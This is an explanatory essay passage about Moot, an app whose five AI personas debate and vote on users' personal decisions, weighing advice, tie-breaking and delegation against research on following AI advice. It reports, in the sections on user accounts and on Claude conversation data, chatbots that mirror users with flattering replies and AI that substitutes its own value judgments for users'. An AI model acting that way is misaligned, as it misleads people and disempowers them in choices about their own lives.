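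| Writing down a choice first | Not isolated in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, where everyone did it | Plausible, with a risk of stubbornness |
| Leaving out the vote | No direct comparison found | Plausible |

A few researchers have begun to study people facing real decisions. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), 62 people in the middle of a major life decision wrote down everything they could think of before an AI joined in. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes a similar study with an AI that asks questions and avoids telling people what to do. It compares a version that adapts its questions to the user's pattern of thinking with one that does not track it. Neither version gives a verdict, so the comparison cannot show what a vote like Moot's would add or take away.

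## What it means to hand over a decision about one's own life

Moot's vote has no effect until the user acts on it. Some users may treat it as advice or use it to break a tie. Others may follow it simply because the panel recommended it, which amounts to delegating the decision. Most of the worry about apps like Moot concerns this last use.

### One vote, three uses

In an invented example, an office manager asks Moot whether to leave her job and retrain as a nurse. The training takes three years, during which she and her husband would live mainly on his salary. The panel votes 3 to 2 for retraining.

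She could take the vote as advice. The Skeptic warned about the lost income, so she goes through the household budget with her husband and finds they could manage. She retrains because she wants to work with patients and they can afford it. If the budget had looked worse, she would have stayed in her job even though the majority voted for retraining.

She could use the vote to break a tie. Suppose she did the sums months ago, has talked to two nurses and would be content with either life. She decides before opening the app to do whatever the panel recommends. The vote then picks between two options she herself has already judged acceptable.

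Or she could delegate the decision. She hasn't worked out how much she wants to be a nurse, or how much a steady income matters to her. She skips the arguments, sees the result of the vote and applies for a place.

The reason she could give a friend for retraining is better evidence of which of these she did than the outcome, which is the same in every version.

| Use of the vote | Her reason | What the panel needs to be good at |
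|---|---|---|
| Advice | "I want to work with patients, and we can afford it." | Raising points she had missed |
| Tie-breaking | "I'd have been happy either way, so I let an app pick." | Producing an answer |
| Delegation | "The panel voted for it." | Knowing what is best for her |

Delegating a decision to Moot requires more skill from the panel than any other use of the app, and there is no evidence that the panel has it. Breaking a tie requires almost none, so a coin would work as well, and the user would be less likely to mistake the result for a judgment about her life.

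Philosophers make a similar distinction when they discuss deference to experts. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should add the output of a highly reliable AI to the rest of their evidence rather than let it replace their own reasons, partly because replacement encourages uncritical deference. Even the view Lange rejects covers only AIs that have been shown to be more reliable than the user, and Moot has not been.

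Delegation also differs somewhat from cognitive surrender, which involves minimal scrutiny. A person can delegate knowingly, after thinking about whom to trust. The office manager who skips the arguments is both delegating and surrendering.

### The argument against delegating

Steven Shaw, one of the two Wharton researchers, summarized the argument in Pillay's TIME article *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (2026). He accepted that AI is useful for structured tasks such as coding, but said that some things in life have no right answer and people can only decide them for themselves. He asked, "If you're not making those decisions yourself, who are you?"

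The argument seems to depend on three premises:

1. Some choices have no best answer independent of the chooser's values.
2. Making those choices is part of how people form their values.
3. An outside verdict replaces that work.

If all three are true, delegating such a choice costs people something even when it turns out well.

Pillay also retells an internet fable from 2012 about a magic earring whose advice is always better than the wearer's own ideas. Its wearers live unusually happy lives, but after they die, the parts of their brains used for higher decision-making turn out to have withered. Readers who find this disturbing presumably think something besides happiness matters.

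*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defends a strong form of that view. It defines autonomy as the capacity to direct one's own life, from one's own motives and without external control, and argues that no reward could make up for losing it. The paper mentions people who saw no reason to free a happy slave, a position few would accept today.

Slavery and a lifetime with the earring involve an almost total loss of control, unlike a single vote on a career change. These examples therefore cannot show that using Moot once does any harm, and the premises need to hold for ordinary decisions too.

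### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is true of part of most personal decisions. The office manager's question has factual parts, such as how many trainee nurses drop out, and an outside source may well know more about those than she does. The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* describes an argument for going further. Engineers and insurers predict better from records of similar cases than from hunches, so perhaps an AI with a wider view than any human should also decide what is right.

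That reasoning works less well for personal decisions. Records could show how satisfied most nurses are after ten years, but not how much this woman should mind living on less for three years. The essay also describes the moral version of this outside view as impartial, meaning that one's own interests count no more than anyone else's. Impartiality may be a good standard for dividing up ventilators, but it is an odd one for choosing a career, where the chooser's own preferences ought to count for more.

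The second premise is plausible but hard to test. Someone who turns down a promotion to see more of their children finds out how much family matters to them, and perhaps also decides it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) start from a similar view, as an assumption rather than a finding, in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They treat values as something each person must discover, and write that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions.

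People can also form values by living with choices they did not make. A child whose parents insist on piano lessons may come to love music, and the office manager might discover on a hospital ward that nursing suits her. Many choices, such as what to have for dinner, are too small to shape anyone's values. How much people lose by delegating therefore depends on what they delegate and how often. The Next Web cites reporting by Joanna Stern, NBC's chief technology analyst, on users who begin by asking AI about dinner or clothes and gradually move on to careers and relationships. If many users do this, the habit of delegating matters more than any single vote.

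People have always asked friends, elders and even chance what to do, so outside help is compatible with running one's own life. But a friend's advice differs from an AI's. In *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026), Karthik Sarma, a physician and AI scientist, gave the example of someone planning to propose. He said that a best friend's opinion would be valuable, while a chatbot has no standpoint of its own and tends to mirror the user. Moot's personas have assigned standpoints, which partly answers this objection, but they have never met the user's partner, as a best friend might have.

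*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 992 people discussed relationship problems with a language model every day for five days. The study found that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek it from humans. How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

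The third premise is the weakest, because a verdict replaces a person's thinking only if the person stops thinking once they have it. If the office manager feels disappointed when the panel recommends retraining, she has learned something about what she wants. She can then ignore the vote and still benefit from having seen it. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified, so at least some people look at the reasons.

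Others are stuck, and if they have already gone over the same considerations for a year, a verdict may replace nothing more than another year of doing so. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, told Haupt about people with social anxiety who finally asked someone on a date because Google's Gemini had helped them write the message. She has also seen people become so dependent on AI-written replies that they felt like strangers in their own relationships.

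When people use AI may also matter. Pillay describes an experiment in which people analysed documents and wrote an argument. When they had enough time, those who used AI from the start did worse, partly because they narrowed their thinking too soon. Those who used it after thinking through the issue engaged more deeply with opposing views. Shaw says he delegates many things to AI but tries to think first.

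The argument is therefore a good reason not to make a habit of delegating important choices. It is a much weaker objection to consulting Moot once when stuck, or to using it and continuing to think after the vote.

### What users say they gain

The published accounts come from people who consulted ordinary chatbots, not Moot. The Next Web repeats two of them from other publications. Carolyn Yoo, a former software engineer in New York, consulted Claude about quitting her job, telling her parents and dealing with a friend who had hurt her feelings. She described Claude as a combination of therapist and life coach. Dominic Frisby, a financial writer, asked a chatbot for relationship advice and found the answer more useful than anything a human friend had offered.

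Two young people in Utrecht gave more detail in *'I see ChatGPT as a wise companion or advisor'*, published by DUB, the university's news site. Jeronimo, a recent economics graduate, has asked ChatGPT about his finances, job search and diet, and it helped him decide when to end a relationship. He called this "a form of guidance, not like it made the decision for me", and said it gave him a more logical view when emotions might have driven him.

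Connor, a third-year student, argued with some friends and asked ChatGPT who was right. He expected his mother to tell him to forget those friends, and felt awkward asking other friends. ChatGPT took the friends' side, which he found "eye-opening". He also said typing out his thoughts gives him a moment to reflect. A Moot user might get that benefit before any persona replies.

These people mostly describe taking advice. They value a source that is always available, that they can ask without embarrassment, and that seems neutral in their disputes. A chatbot can seem more neutral than it is, because it has heard only one side and people often see flattering replies as objective. Jeronimo tries to prevent flattery with a standing instruction to challenge his assumptions and look for flaws in his reasoning. He says it works, but neither he nor Connor can know what would have happened if they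 had asked someone else.

Femke van Veelen-Van Haaren, a psychologist for students at Utrecht University, told DUB that people get less practice in independent judgment if they mostly ask "What should I do?" instead of "What options are there?" She also worries that constantly getting answers makes it harder to learn to tolerate uncertainty, and points out that most mistakes at students' age can be repaired. The debate among Moot's personas could show users their options, but the personas also vote on what users should do.

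### A trial of following AI advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people act on an AI's personal advice and feel better for it. It recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a second survey.

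In the personal-advice groups, 75.6% of people reported following the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the advice was about things like their hobbies. The topic therefore accounts for a difference of about 16 percentage points, and a large share of people seem willing to act on almost any suggestion from a friendly chatbot, or at least to report that they did.

People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed the advice, and more than 60% followed the most consequential advice. Giving the AI personal details about the participant slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

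The researchers detected no lasting benefit from following the advice. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the second survey, the two groups' well-being was about the same. People who followed the advice did report greater improvements than those who ignored it, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

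The trial had no comparison group that went without a conversation, so it cannot show whether discussing a problem with an AI is better than doing nothing. Two to three weeks is also a short time to judge a new career, and well-being is only one sign of a good decision. The trial relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and a safety filter blocked potentially harmful advice before anyone saw it.

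For Moot, the main lesson is that an AI's recommendation can affect what people do outside the app. The comparison is loose, because participants had a long exchange with one adviser, who could suggest small steps such as having a conversation or updating a CV, whereas Moot chooses between options. People might find a clear vote easier to follow than a list of suggestions, but two dissenting advisers might put them off. Even if most users followed the panel and felt good about it, the hobby group's results suggest that this would be little evidence of the advice's quality.

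### What happened when a coin decided

The economist Steven Levitt studied a much simpler way to settle a personal decision. In 2013 he launched a website where people struggling with a choice could toss a virtual coin. One side meant making a change and the other meant keeping things as they were. In *Heads or Tails* (2016), he analysed 22,511 tosses, about 8,000 of them on important questions such as whether to leave a job, end a relationship or have a child. He surveyed people two and six months later.

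The coin toss had some influence even on important choices. In both surveys, people whose coin came up for change were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people whose coin came up against it. About a fifth of this difference may be due to who answered the survey, because people who followed the coin were more likely to respond.

Levitt used the coin to estimate how a change affects happiness. People who leave a job differ in many ways from people who stay, so a direct comparison would be misleading. But chance alone decided who was told to change. He therefore took the difference in happiness between the two coin groups and divided it by the difference in how many people made a change:

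effect of changing = difference in happiness / difference in share who changed

On important questions, people whose coin toss came up in favor of change were about 0.24 points happier after six months, on a scale from 1 to 10. Dividing by 0.112 gives an estimated gain of about 2.2 points for the people whose choice depended on the coin. The estimate after two months was 0.6 points and could easily have been due to chance.

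| Question | Extra share who changed because of the coin | Estimated gain in happiness after six months | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important questions | 11.2 points | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Should I quit my job? | 7.0 points | 5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Should I break up? | 15.7 points | 2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Should I go back to school? | 13.3 points | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Should I start my own business? | 7.7 points | 5.3 | −5.9 to 16.4 |

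The estimates for single questions are very rough. The range for starting a business is wider than the happiness scale. The method also assumes that the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do. If being told to change cheered people up by a tenth of a point whether or not they obeyed, dividing by 0.112 would turn that into an apparent gain of about 0.9 points. The participants were mostly followers of Levitt's *Freakonomics* work who liked the idea of tossing a coin over a major decision.

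Levitt's experiment did not test whether delegating a hard choice makes people happier, because everyone tossed a coin and there was no group that decided without one. It compared people whose toss came up for change with people whose toss came up against it, and the result suggests that people who can't decide tend to be too cautious. The journal version of *Heads or Tails* (2021) also reports that those whose toss favored change were more satisfied with their decisions. In a publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommended choosing the change whenever one cannot decide, a rule that can be followed without a coin or a panel.

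If Levitt is right, Moot could help people who are stuck by recommending change more often than they would choose it themselves. A cautious panel could do the opposite. Nobody has published data on whether Moot's votes favour change or caution. Because the votes come with arguments, they might also persuade people who already lean strongly one way, and Levitt's estimates don't apply to those people.

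Levitt let people choose between a single coin toss and the best two out of three, and about 56% chose the longer version. With a fair coin the odds are the same, and he found no clear difference in what people did afterwards. Some people may prefer a procedure that looks more thorough, and a vote by Moot's five personas could have the same appeal.

### Handing decisions to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues looked for delegation in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to classify the conversations instead of reading them. They rated the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. Delegating a moral judgment or a value-laden decision counted as a risk, even if no harm was visible.

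Even the most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Moot's own recommended uses include many of the topics where the rate was highest.

In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample, the researchers found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Typically, the user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and immediately regretted it. The researchers' summary of these cases includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true number could be higher, because many people who regret a decision never go back to tell the chatbot.

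In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had an above-average share of positive ratings. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. People may like having a decision made for them until they see the result. This is another reason to give little weight to Moot's star ratings.

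Some of the researchers' categories fit Moot quite well. At the lowest level of risk, the AI offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values, without imposing a judgment. Moot's debate could offer several perspectives, but the vote adds a judgment. In the worst cases, users returned for instructions at every step, over dozens or hundreds of messages. A single question to Moot is very different from that, although a subscriber could ask a new one every day.

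Sharma and colleagues write that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that losing a skill matters only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or live by their values. Their data cannot show how many of the people who asked Claude what to do were taking advice, breaking a tie or delegating the decision, because most of what people do next happens outside the chat.

### Who is responsible for the choice

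If the office manager retrains and hates it, she and her husband will live with the lost income, while The General and The Sage will lose nothing. Human advisers do not share all the consequences either, but a friend who urged her to retrain might lend her money or at least have to face her. Sharma and colleagues compare an AI adviser to a doctor, who also has great influence over people who know less. Doctors train in medical ethics, which requires them to respect the patient's autonomy and act in the patient's interest, but the personas have no comparable duties.

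Because Moot copies the form of a committee, a majority vote may still make a user feel that three others share responsibility for the choice. Members of a human committee do share responsibility, because each can be asked to explain their vote. No study has tested whether AI personas create this feeling. It might help someone carry out a choice they had already thought through, but it might also make them less careful beforehand and quicker to blame the app afterwards. Some of the regretful Claude users did blame the chatbot, with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things".

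Many personal decisions also affect someone the user owes an explanation. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that when judges, doctors or citizens outsource a high-stakes decision to AI, they risk degrading their own dignity and that of the people the decision affects. On this view, the harm can occur even if the AI always agrees with human experts. The argument concerns people who already have obligations to others, and spouses seem to have obligations of that kind.

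Couples and families already use AI to settle arguments. Ruud Hortensius, a researcher at Utrecht University, told DUB about a couple in one of his studies who used a voice assistant to decide who was right. Jimmie Manning, a professor of communication studies, told Haupt that some young people show AI answers to parents or partners as proof that they won. His students report that the other person usually makes excuses or rolls their eyes. Moot users could easily use a 3-to-2 vote the same way.

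The office manager's husband might reasonably want to know why she is willing to give up her salary for three years. If she took the vote as advice, she can give him her reasons. If she used it to break a tie, she can explain why she would be content either way, and he can say whether he would be too. If she delegated the decision, she can only show him the result, and he has no way to discuss it with the five AI personas that voted.
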